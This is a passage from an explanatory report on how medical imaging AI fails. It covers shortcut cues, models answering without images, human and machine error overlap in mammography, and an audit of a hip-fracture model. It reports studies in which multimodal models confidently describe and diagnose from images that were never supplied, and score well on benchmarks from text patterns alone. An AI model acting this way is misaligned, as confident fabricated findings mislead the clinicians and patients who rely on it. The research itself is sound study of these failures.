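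*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports a result that looks less impressive but is more believable. Its model had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets, three of them external. At one fixed threshold it found only 45% to 52% of the infected patients, but it performed about equally well on all four datasets. The weaker models probably harmed few patients, since DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of them was "rare or nonexistent".

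### Answering without the image

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 take an image and a written question together. For these models the question itself can be the shortcut. Ahmed and colleagues express this as the difference between the lowest average loss a model can reach from the question alone and the lowest it can reach from the question and the image:

**Loss(question only) − Loss(question and image) = I(A; V | Q)**

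The term on the right is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If a question describes an elderly smoker who is coughing blood, lung cancer is a good guess even without the scan. The image then adds little, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring it. Ordinary training data also contain few questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model gets little training in declining to answer.

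In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of published medical puzzles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from JAMA. Its accuracy without the images is weak evidence of a fault, because the puzzles also describe the patient, and a good doctor would use that description too.

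The researchers therefore picked 175 of the New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, when guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the answer options lowered the score without images to 32.0%, and replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered it to 20%. So the model had been getting information from the familiar set of options, perhaps because the published questions were in its training data. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response to a missing image but counts as an error on the benchmark.

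Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. On average, more than 60% of the time, the models described the missing picture without expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan and gave the stroke's location. When the researchers asked it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, it reported diseases much more often than normal results. The diseases included heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent care.

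The rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes another test, by the student Siddharth Vohra, in which models invented a diagnosis only 18% of the time. The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's age, gender and race. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients whose chest x-ray was missing.

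Asadi and colleagues' best-known finding is that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. This figure is a simple ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them, so it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks has yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80% with images could keep more than 60% of that accuracy by guessing at random. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a fairer measure that subtracts the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. On two benchmarks, a small model kept 83% and 85% of its accuracy by the simple ratio, but 27% and 66% by the fairer measure.

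Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to apply the same correction to some of their results. The table shows the corrected results for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
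| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them, so its lead on this benchmark came from the images. Its scores conflict with the paper's claim that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Still, all three models scored far better without images than they would have by guessing.

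The same team trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest x-rays with the x-rays removed. The model had only 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but on unseen questions from the same benchmark it beat every leading model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had no x-rays to learn from, so its score can't reflect skill at reading them. Like the pneumonia network, it had learned patterns particular to one source and was then tested on data from that source. This is a serious problem for the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the larger models used the same patterns.

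As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models could answer without the image, which removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy questions, with the images restored, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is worse than guessing, and part of the fall probably comes from the method, which deletes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those where the text points toward a wrong answer. The researchers recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved.

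More recent tests give similar results. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% on six medical benchmarks, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) used specialist exams for doctors and dentists. Only GPT-5.6 beat the approximate human reference, but across the models tested, the question text was more useful than the image, and scores were lower on questions where the image mattered most. Stronger models may behave better than these averages suggest. Ahmed and colleagues found that in one family of open models, the rate of answering from blank or wrong images fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

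Training can reduce the problem more directly. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on ordinary questions with the correct images, it became much worse, answering 96% of the time when the image was blank or wrong. They then added blank and mismatched images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. Together with an earlier training stage that taught the models to match questions with images, this cut the rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten open models. The automated judge tended to overcount, so the true rates are probably lower. The training also made the models sometimes refuse when the image was good. In four training runs of one model, this happened in 3.5% to 25% of cases.

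The models learned to refuse blank images most easily. The same four runs still answered 24% of the time when the image was the right kind but the wrong picture, and chest x-rays were among the hardest. In a hospital, an example of this error would be one patient's x-ray filed under another patient's name.

### What a pass or a fail shows

The experiments so far use four basic tests, and none of them settles the matter alone.

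| Test | A fail | What it shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Correct answers become wrong | The model needed the cue, or something else that the edit changed | It may use a different cue |
| Add the cue to healthy cases | False alarms rise | The cue can push the model to a diagnosis by itself | It may use a different cue |
| Withhold the image | The model beats chance or describes a picture | The text or the benchmark's patterns can supply answers | It may use the wrong part of the image |
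| Test at another site | Performance drops | Something the model relied on did not carry over | The same shortcut may exist at both sites |

Removing a cue without changing anything else is difficult, as the cropped moles showed. In many exam questions the right answer is the longest, so Wang and colleagues rewrote options until it no longer stood out, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, as one would expect if they had been following length and not just finding the new wording harder. The researchers did not try to erase medical devices from images, because doing so could damage the medical evidence.

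Editing an image is a much better way to find out which cues a model relies on than reading the model's own explanation. Wang and colleagues also removed arrows and circles from 200 images. Some models had often mentioned these marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, so they had detected the marks without depending on them.

Withholding the image shows that a model can answer without it, but not that the model ignores an image it has. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that this limits the whole method, because the output alone cannot show whether an answer came from the image. Swapping the image is more informative. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored images would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was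 using the images, though not reliably. Some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

Testing a model at another hospital can mislead in both directions. Performance can drop for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as different labelling. At Mount Sinai, for example, an x-ray counted as pneumonia even if the radiologist had only raised the possibility. A model can also do well while still using a shortcut, if the shortcut is part of normal medical practice. A model that relies on chest drains could pass at every hospital, because doctors everywhere use them.

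### Could the cue be a real sign of disease?

Doctors don't know every sign of every disease, so a model might find a faint pattern that predicts illness and that nobody has described. A team that treated every unfamiliar cue as a shortcut would discard the discovery. Familiar cues can be ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues point out that a chest tube may be the finding a model is meant to detect in one task and a shortcut in another.

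The best evidence comes from datasets in which sick and healthy patients come from the same wards and scanners in equal proportions. A cue that only identifies the ward then becomes useless, while a real sign of disease keeps its value. Zech and colleagues used a balanced dataset of this kind, and their model still reached an AUC of 0.739, which the difference between hospitals could not explain. The model performed about as well in Indiana.

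Researchers can also test a cue by changing it without changing the disease. Ink fails this test because drawing on a harmless mole doesn't make it malignant. A pattern in the tissue itself is harder to edit, so researchers have to follow patients instead. The pattern should be visible before diagnosis or treatment, and it should predict what a biopsy or later scan finds, at several hospitals with different equipment.

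A cue's location in the image is weak evidence that it is medically relevant. Most regions of an NIH chest X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a model whose saliency map highlights the lungs could still be relying on traces of the scanner.

Some cues are linked to disease but add little to what a doctor already knows. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on portable x-rays from inpatient wards (41.1%) than on those from the emergency department (32.8%), so the ward helps predict pneumonia, but the doctor already knows where her patient is. DeGrave described a similar case to the Allen School, in which a model infers COVID-19 partly from a patient's age. He called such a shortcut "not wrong per se", but objected that doctors would not expect it or be able to see it. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age, and assumes that the model's score reflects only the lungs,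 would count age twice.

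## Do machines and human readers fail on the same cases?

Different methods don't guarantee different errors. A neural network might rely on a letter printed on the X-ray while a radiologist studies the lung, but both can miss the same patient if the disease is faint enough. How well doctors and software catch each other's mistakes depends on how often both get the same case wrong.

### How radiologists miss things

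Eye tracking has helped researchers distinguish the failures of perception behind most human errors in imaging. In *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-Making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest x-rays for small lumps. In about 30% of the misses, the reader never looked near the lump. In about 25%, the reader looked at it too briefly to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the reader looked at it for some time but did not report it.

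*Fool Me Twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) reviewed delayed diagnoses and attributed 22% of the errors to *satisfaction of search*, the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. In another 42%, the reader simply overlooked the finding.

Some human misses look inexplicable. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lumps in CT scans of the lungs. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, and 12 of those had looked straight at it.

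To someone who knew nothing about the experiment, this error would seem at least as strange as a model missing a plainly displaced fracture, so strangeness alone does not separate machine errors from human ones. But psychologists had predicted this error and could say when it was likely to happen, because they already knew that people who concentrate on one target often fail to notice another. Nobody can yet predict when a model will miss a plainly displaced fracture.

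### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a doctor and a model are each right on 95% of cases, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 90.25% of cases and both wrong on 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. Any two accurate readers will agree on most cases, even if their errors are unrelated.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), who study human and machine vision, proposed a correction in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took Cohen's kappa, an established statistic for agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each decision maker was right or wrong on each case. They called the result *error consistency*:

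**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If the two accuracies are *p* and *q*, chance agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Kappa is 0 when the errors overlap only as much as expected by chance at those accuracies, and 1 when both err on exactly the same cases.

Geirhos and his co-authors measured kappa for people and neural networks naming everyday objects in altered pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes. It was barely above zero between people and networks but high between networks, even those with considerably different designs. A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and others found that networks trained on far more images made errors more like people's, though a gap remained.

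The results differ for mammograms, which are x-rays of the breast. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 women in Seoul who had had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. They ran the women's mammograms through Insight MMG, a commercial product from Lunit, and compared its findings with the radiologists' original reports. The software found 271 of the cancers (59.7%) and the radiologists found 243 (53.5%). The last column below shows the counts to expect if their errors were unrelated.

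| | Actual cancers | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both found it | 205 | 145 |
| Neither found it | 145 | 85 |
| Only the software found it | 66 | 126 |
| Only the radiologists found it | 38 | 98 |

Observed agreement is (205 + 145) / 454, or 0.77. Chance agreement is 0.597 × 0.535 + 0.403 × 0.465, or 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.54 using unrounded values. The software and the radiologists missed the same cancers much more often than they would by chance, although they disagreed on 104.

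Some of this overlap comes from cancers that did not show on the mammogram at all, so no reader could have found them there. Doctors found many of these cancers by ultrasound or MRI. Including the invisible cancers raises kappa, and the effect could be large. If 100 of the 145 cancers that both missed were invisible (an invented number, for illustration), kappa for the rest would be only 0.27.

The study also has no second radiologist's reading of the same films, so we can't tell whether 0.54 is lower than the overlap between two radiologists. That figure also covers only the women with cancer. Among 454 similar women without cancer, the software raised 28 false alarms, and radiologists had cleared 25 of those 28 women based on their mammograms.

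### Which cancers each one misses

The disagreements in Seoul were not random. Of the cancers that only radiologists found, 68% were in women who had kept the first affected breast after surgery. Of those that only the software found, 59% were in women who had had it removed. Adding up the published counts shows where the software's advantage came from:

| Earlier surgery | Found by software | Found by radiologists |
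|---|---|---|
| Part of the breast removed | 135 | 134 |
| Whole breast removed | 136 | 109 |

Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists are better at recognising tissue distorted by surgery. But the new cancers were in the other breast, which surgeons had not operated on. A simpler explanation is that radiologists look for differences between the left and right breasts, which they can't do after a mastectomy. If so, the software did better mainly where radiologists couldn't make this comparison. The study didn't test this explanation, and the women in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

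The European study *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 cancers that only Lunit's software had missed and 11 that only radiologists had missed. The cancers were selected from 1,829 mammography exams that several radiologists had already read. Those the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the radiologists missed.

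Fourteen other radiologists then examined the 26 cancers without knowing who had missed which. They saw no lesion in 29% of readings of the cancers the software had missed, compared with 16% for the cancers people had missed. They also rated the human misses as very likely to be malignant more often. In this small sample, the tumours that people missed were larger and more visible than those the software missed.

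The way the cancers were selected partly explains this. A cancer counted as missed by people if a single reader had missed it, even if others had found it, so the group could include momentary lapses on fairly easy films. Ten of the 11 cancers in the group also came from one centre, in Padua. The sample is too small to support a general rule about size, but it is evidence against the assumption that software usually misses the obvious cancers.

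The best evidence of shared difficulty comes from a much larger group of readers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used 600 difficult cases from the tests that Britain's breast screening programme gives its staff, and compared Lunit's software with 1,258 radiologists and other trained readers on 328 confirmed cancers. The average reader missed about 17% of the cancers. The software failed to mark the location of 13, for which the median human error rate was 62.6%. So people also found most of these 13 cancers very hard to detect.

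One of the exceptions was a woman with a 17 mm area of distorted tissue that proved to be a high-grade cancer. Only 9% of readers missed it. The software marked the area but scored it 7, below the threshold of 10, and gave a score of 15 to a spot behind the nipple that few or no readers had marked. A test that counts results by breast would record this as a success, because the software recalled a breast that contained cancer. In a clinic, the patient might have had a biopsy in the wrong place.

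Another woman had three tumours in one breast. The software gave two of them scores of 96 and 99 but did not flag the third, which about 63% of readers also missed. Taib and colleagues point out that the third tumour could have changed the operation from removing part of the breast to removing all of it.

The software's assessment of the breast conflicted with its assessment of the individual tumours in only five of the 318 breasts with cancer. Requiring the right location lowered sensitivity more for people than for the software. The average for people fell from 87.5% to 83.2%, while the software's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5%.

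All three mammography studies tested versions of the same product. Lunit funded the British study but had no part in producing it. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence about mammography software in general than agreement among studies of different products would be.

### Using different evidence for the same answer

Comparing errors cannot show whether a person and a machine reach their correct answers in the same way. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, investigated this question by removing information from mammograms and observing whose performance got worse. They blurred 720 exams to nine levels, from none to severe. Blurring removes fine detail, such as sharp edges and tiny specks, and leaves broad areas of light and dark.

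Ten radiologists read all 720 exams, but each saw an exam only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because remembering an earlier version would have influenced a second reading. Each radiologist therefore covered only a ninth of the combinations of exam and blur. Five neural networks covered all of them. To compare the two groups, the researchers fitted this model to the answers:

**Probability of answering "cancer" = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)**

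Here *b* is the general tendency to report cancer in a given type of case, *μ* is how suspicious the particular exam looks, and *ν* is how readily the particular reader reports cancer. *γ* is the effect of blur, with a separate value for each level of blur and type of lesion. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the other terms add up to 1, the probability is 73% without blur, and a *γ* of −1 lowers it to 50%. By separating the terms, the researchers could estimate the effect of blur without confusing it with the effect of a cautious reader or an easy exam, and could fill in the readings that the radiologists had not made.

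The study compared radiologists and neural networks separately on two types of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to zoom in to see. Soft tissue lesions are larger masses and distortions. Blur made microcalcifications harder for both groups. Radiologists got steadily worse as mild blur increased and then levelled off, while the networks held steady under mild blur and got worse when it was severe. On soft tissue lesions, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate.

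When the researchers combined the two types, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. In a hypothetical example, blur lowers radiologists' accuracy by 20 percentage points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers networks' accuracy by 10 points on each. If the two types are equally common, both groups lose 10 points on average. Averaging hides the difference between the two groups here, just as it can hide a failing subclass.

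Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images and found that they separated cancerous from non-cancerous soft tissue about as well as the original networks had on sharp ones. The researchers concluded that the original networks had depended on shortcut features in the fine detail. They suspect that the networks followed the edges of a mass while radiologists used its bright interior. Dense breast tissue often hides those edges, so a network that relies on them could do badly in a population with denser breasts.

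Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams, and the researchers blurred only the inside or only the outside of those regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside affected the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. The edge of a mass should mostly lie inside the region that a radiologist marks, so the networks must also have used detail elsewhere. The exams contained only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, and the networks are now old. The result is evidence that such differences can exist, but weaker evidence that current products have them.

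### Errors in models that explain themselves

General-purpose models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers another way to compare their mistakes with people's. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, collected 50 difficult images, each with a single clear diagnosis. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. The researchers then sorted the mistakes in the models' written reasoning, with these examples from GPT-5:

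| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing a visible finding | Overlooked a balloon-like swelling at the bladder end of a ureter |
| Reporting an absent finding | Described multiple cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
| Wrong location | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the heart |
| Wrong interpretation | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a separated collarbone joint |
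| Stopping too early | Settled on one brain disorder from a single affected area |
| Conclusion contradicts findings | Listed signs of overinflated lungs, then called the x-ray normal |

The researchers also noted four biases familiar from studies of doctors. One is favouring diagnoses that come easily to mind. GPT-5 often chose common emergencies, such as pneumonia, for chest images that showed something rarer.

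Many of these errors look human, but some resemblance was inevitable because Datta and colleagues started from existing lists of radiologists' errors. Errors that fit the same description may also have different causes. A tired radiologist may stop searching after the first finding, while a model that writes "no further explanations needed" may have processed the whole image and still chosen the wrong answer. The last type in the table is the hardest to explain in human terms, since a radiologist who had just described overinflated lungs would be unlikely to call the film normal.

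The scores have since risen quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro through its web interface and an average of 57% over three runs with more computation. The model also diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

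A second version of the exam, with 200 cases and 16 models, also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* (2026), radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost equal to the radiologists, but scored below Fable 5 once confidence counted. The remaining gap therefore comes largely from confident errors, which a doctor has the least reason to check.

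Average scores on these exams reveal little about which cases are difficult for people and for models. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) address this more directly in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude models, in 12 configurations, the written exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialist training. For each of 828 questions, they compared the share of people who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did.

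The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that people and models ranked the questions identically. It fell short of 1 partly because all 12 configurations were correct on 81% of the questions, which left little variation to compare. But the correlation was 0.63 in a simulation where the models were stronger candidates who found the same things difficult as people did. The models therefore shared some of people's difficulties but had others of their own.

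Some of those difficulties still surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), tested 18 models on 544 simple puzzles, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual puzzles accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The puzzles came in groups of four close variants. The five best models solved at least one variant in every group, but all four in only 86% of groups on average. The results show that alien failures have persisted despite large gains in ability. The error rates don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose puzzles partly for how shocking a failure would be.

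### Does a reader with different errors help?

The argument for pairing people with software is that each can find what the other misses. The Seoul data show how much the benefit depends on how a hospital combines the two. The table assumes that the radiologists would have given the same answers in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cancers found (of 454) |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 243 (54%) |
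| Software alone | 271 (60%) |
| Act if either flags the mammogram | 309 (68%) |
| Radiologists read only what the software flags | 205 (45%) |

Using the software as a second reader, and acting on a flag from either it or the radiologists, finds 66 more cancers than radiologists alone. It would find 126 more if their errors were unrelated, so the overlap removes about half of the possible gain. Replacing the radiologists with software also finds more cancers overall, but misses the 38 that only they had found. The differences in error become a disadvantage when the software decides which mammograms a person reads, because both those 38 cancers and the 66 that only the software had found are then missed.

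Acting on either flag would also produce very roughly 40 to 125 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, given that between 0.3% and 1% of women with a previous breast cancer develop one in the other breast each year. Many patients would probably accept that, judging by the bowel scan survey described earlier, in which people accepted much larger numbers, although that survey asked different patients about a different disease.

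Evidence from outside Seoul also suggests that the extra detections are real. Taib and colleagues cite a Swedish screening study in which the same software flagged 19 women whom two human readers had dismissed, and biopsies confirmed cancer in all 19. In a Norwegian review they cite of cancers that screening had missed, the software had marked the correct location of 93. A panel of four specialists could see no sign of 24 of those cancers even when they looked again.

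Those 24 cases are the most valuable kind of disagreement and also the hardest to act on. A radiologist who checks a flag and sees nothing has good reason to dismiss it, because most false alarms look like that too. The software's score may not help her much, since in Seoul its median was 81 for cancers that radiologists had also found but only 33 for those they had missed. How readers respond to advice they can't confirm therefore matters as much as how often it is right.

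The opposing argument is that software repeats its errors. Suppose each radiologist misses tumours with a certain appearance 30% of the time, independently of the others, and one AI product always misses them. Two radiologists would both miss such a tumour in 9% of patients who have one, while two copies of the product would miss it in all of them, at every hospital that uses the product, and probably again at next year's screening. Buying a second product might not help much either, if medical networks share errors as the networks in the object-naming experiments did.

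General-purpose models are less repetitive. Datta and colleagues ran each model three times on the same 50 images and used a form of kappa to measure how well the scores matched. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, so some of its errors appeared in some runs but not others. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about zero, even though it was wrong on nearly every image in every run. When almost every answer is wrong, chance alone explains almost all of the agreement, so kappa cannot distinguish a consistent failure from an erratic one.

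A repeated error does the most damage when no person looks at the case. A competent reader can often catch an alien failure if she reads the image herself before being reassured that the software flagged nothing. Repetition also makes an error easier to study and correct. Researchers can give a model the same image again and alter it to find out what changes the answer, which they can't do with a radiologist's momentary lapse. Makino and colleagues largely removed their networks' dependence on fine detail in soft tissue by retraining them on blurred images, and a manufacturer could send a correction like that to every hospital at once.

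## What did an audit find in a model that outperformed radiologists?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues kept testing the Adelaide model after it outperformed the radiologists, which is how they learned it had missed the displaced fracture. They tried the model on films from another hospital, compared its results across subgroups, and had a radiologist look at every error it made in the reader study. The subgroup comparison, which many studies already include, showed nothing obviously wrong. The other two checks revealed problems serious enough to keep the model out of a hospital.

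### A clear win

In the reader study of 200 fractured and 200 sound hips, the model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the five radiologists. At its operating point, the model found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly identified 99.5% of the sound hips as unfractured. The best radiologist found 94.5% of the fractures, two fewer than the model, and no doctor correctly identified more than 97.5% of the sound hips.

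According to *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022), the thesis that includes this work, the team wanted the model to find 95% of fractures, about as many as the best human reader. They used the development films to choose the operating point that achieved this, 0.62, so that the test films could not influence the choice.

The five radiologists worked on high-quality monitors. In an emergency department, treatment often begins before a radiologist has written a report, so the team also tested three radiologists on ordinary hospital monitors and five doctors from other specialties. These radiologists had an AUC of 0.943 and the other doctors 0.902, which suggests that the model would help most where no specialist is available. But none of the readers knew anything about the patients except that they had come to an emergency department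 and needed a pelvic x-ray, so a doctor who has examined the patient may do better.

### The same ranking with far more missed fractures

The Stanford films showed 40 hips with fractures and 41 without. The model's AUC on them was 0.980, not significantly different from its AUC in Adelaide. But at the operating point of 0.62, it missed ten of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers judged would make it clinically unusable at Stanford.

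Both results can be true because, as with the ovarian tumour model, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while sensitivity depends on how many fractures score above a fixed threshold. The Stanford films make 1,640 pairs of a fractured and a sound hip, and an AUC of 0.980 means that the model scored the sound hip higher in about 33 of them. No sound hip scored above 0.62, so the 30 fractures that did outranked every sound hip, and all the wrongly ordered pairs involve the ten missed fractures. Those ten appear in 410 pairs, so even they outranked sound hips about 92% of the time.

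A general drop in scores would produce this pattern. Networks like this one usually add up the evidence into a raw total, then convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ from the earlier blurring experiment. Suppose a typical fracture in one hospital has a raw total of 4 and a typical unfractured hip has −6, and that a different scanner lowers every total by 5. The films stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the fracture's score falls from 0.98 to 0.27, and the model no longer flags it.

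The researchers then looked for an operating point that would restore the sensitivity at Stanford. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts.

| Operating point | Fractures found (of 40) | Sound hips cleared (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 30 | 41 |
| 0.0001 | 39 | 36 |

The new setting is better than the old one, but these figures probably overstate its performance, because the researchers chose it using the same 81 films they tested it on. It is also thousands of times lower than the original, so nobody could have reached it with a cautious adjustment in advance.

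Nobody knows why the scores shifted. In the version of the paper in her thesis, Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors admitted that they had no reasonable explanation. The arithmetic above shows that a model's sensitivity can change while its AUC stays the same, although they wrote that, at face value, a model that keeps its AUC should also keep a fairly stable sensitivity. Something similar happens in models that predict a patient's risk from medical records. *Toward universal representations of the living*, a paper on making medical AI work across settings, cites research in which models for predicting kidney injury kept ranking patients well while their risk estimates became steadily less accurate.

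A hospital can catch this problem before it hurts anyone, but only by testing the model on its own patients. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes the usual method, which is to collect a representative set of local films, establish the correct diagnoses and measure the model's performance. At Adelaide's fracture rate of 14%, a hospital would need nearly 300 hips to get 40 fractures. An easier warning sign may be the share of hips the model flags. With a sensitivity of 75% and no false alarms, the model would flag 10.5% of hips instead of 14%, and a hospital that knew its usual fracture rate could notice the shortfall without checking any diagnoses.

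### Subgroup tables that showed nothing unusual

Before looking at the errors, the team listed the subgroups they thought might matter, using schema completion for the types of fracture. This table gives some results from the 400 films in the reader study.

| Subgroup | Hips | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
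| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Fractures through the neck of the bone | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| All hips | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |

The model did slightly worse on the oldest patients, but so did the radiologists. It did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures, of which there were just nine. The radiologists' figures are rough, because their curve rests on five points, one for each reader. Taken literally, the figures would mean that radiologists find severely displaced fractures harder to detect than subtle ones, which is very unlikely.

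*KAISEN* (2026), which deliberately breaks subgroup audits on artificial data, points out that a clean result can mean that there is no problem, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small to reveal anything. The Adelaide table had no row for abnormal bones, so it could not show that the model handled them badly.

The missed displaced fracture is more puzzling, because the table had a row for severe displacement and its AUC was 1.000. The explanation is again that AUC measures ranking, not whether a fracture scores above the threshold. The 74 severely displaced fractures and 200 sound hips make 14,800 pairs, and an AUC that rounds to 1.000 allows at most seven of them to be in the wrong order. If the missed fracture belonged to this group, as its description suggests, it must have scored higher than at least 193 of the 200 sound hips, even though it didn't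 score above the threshold of 0.62.

This makes the error a little less mysterious. The model had responded to something in the film, and a lower operating point would have caught the fracture with no more than seven false alarms among the 200 hips without fractures. The failure is still alien, because no radiologist would have been in doubt. In *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022), Oakden-Rayner said that even a lay person would see that the image was completely abnormal.

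### What the ten errors had in common

The model made ten errors on the 400 films. A radiologist looked at all of them and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones or joints. Some had Paget's disease, and others had a badly deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint.

The errors alone can't give an error rate, because the model might have read dozens of similar hips correctly. So the team went back through all 400 films and found six hips of this kind, three of which the model had misread.

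| | Hips | Missed fractures | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bones or joints | 6 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All other hips | 394 | 7 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Total | 400 | 9 | 1 | 2.5% |

The six hips were 1.5% of the test but accounted for 30% of the errors, including the only false alarm. Apart from the displaced fracture, the other misses showed no obvious pattern.

The team used saliency maps to investigate the displaced fracture. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone. That edge is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve from the thigh bone to the pelvis. Doctors also check this line because a fracture often breaks it. But the maps almost never highlighted the outer edge of the neck, even in films where the fracture had clearly broken that edge and the model's answer was correct.

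In the missed case, the outer edge was plainly broken, but the displaced pieces lined up so that the inner edge still formed a plausible curve. The model may have scored the hip as intact because of this false Shenton's line. This explanation is appealing because it accounts for an otherwise baffling error and can be tested. If it is right, other fractures whose pieces line up this way should score unusually low, and editing the film to break the curve should raise the score.

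The researchers did not report either test, and a saliency map cannot show what in the highlighted region influenced the model's output. In a 2021 article included in the thesis, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommend such maps for audits, where they can help auditors choose what to test next, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular diagnosis.

### How a medical algorithmic audit works

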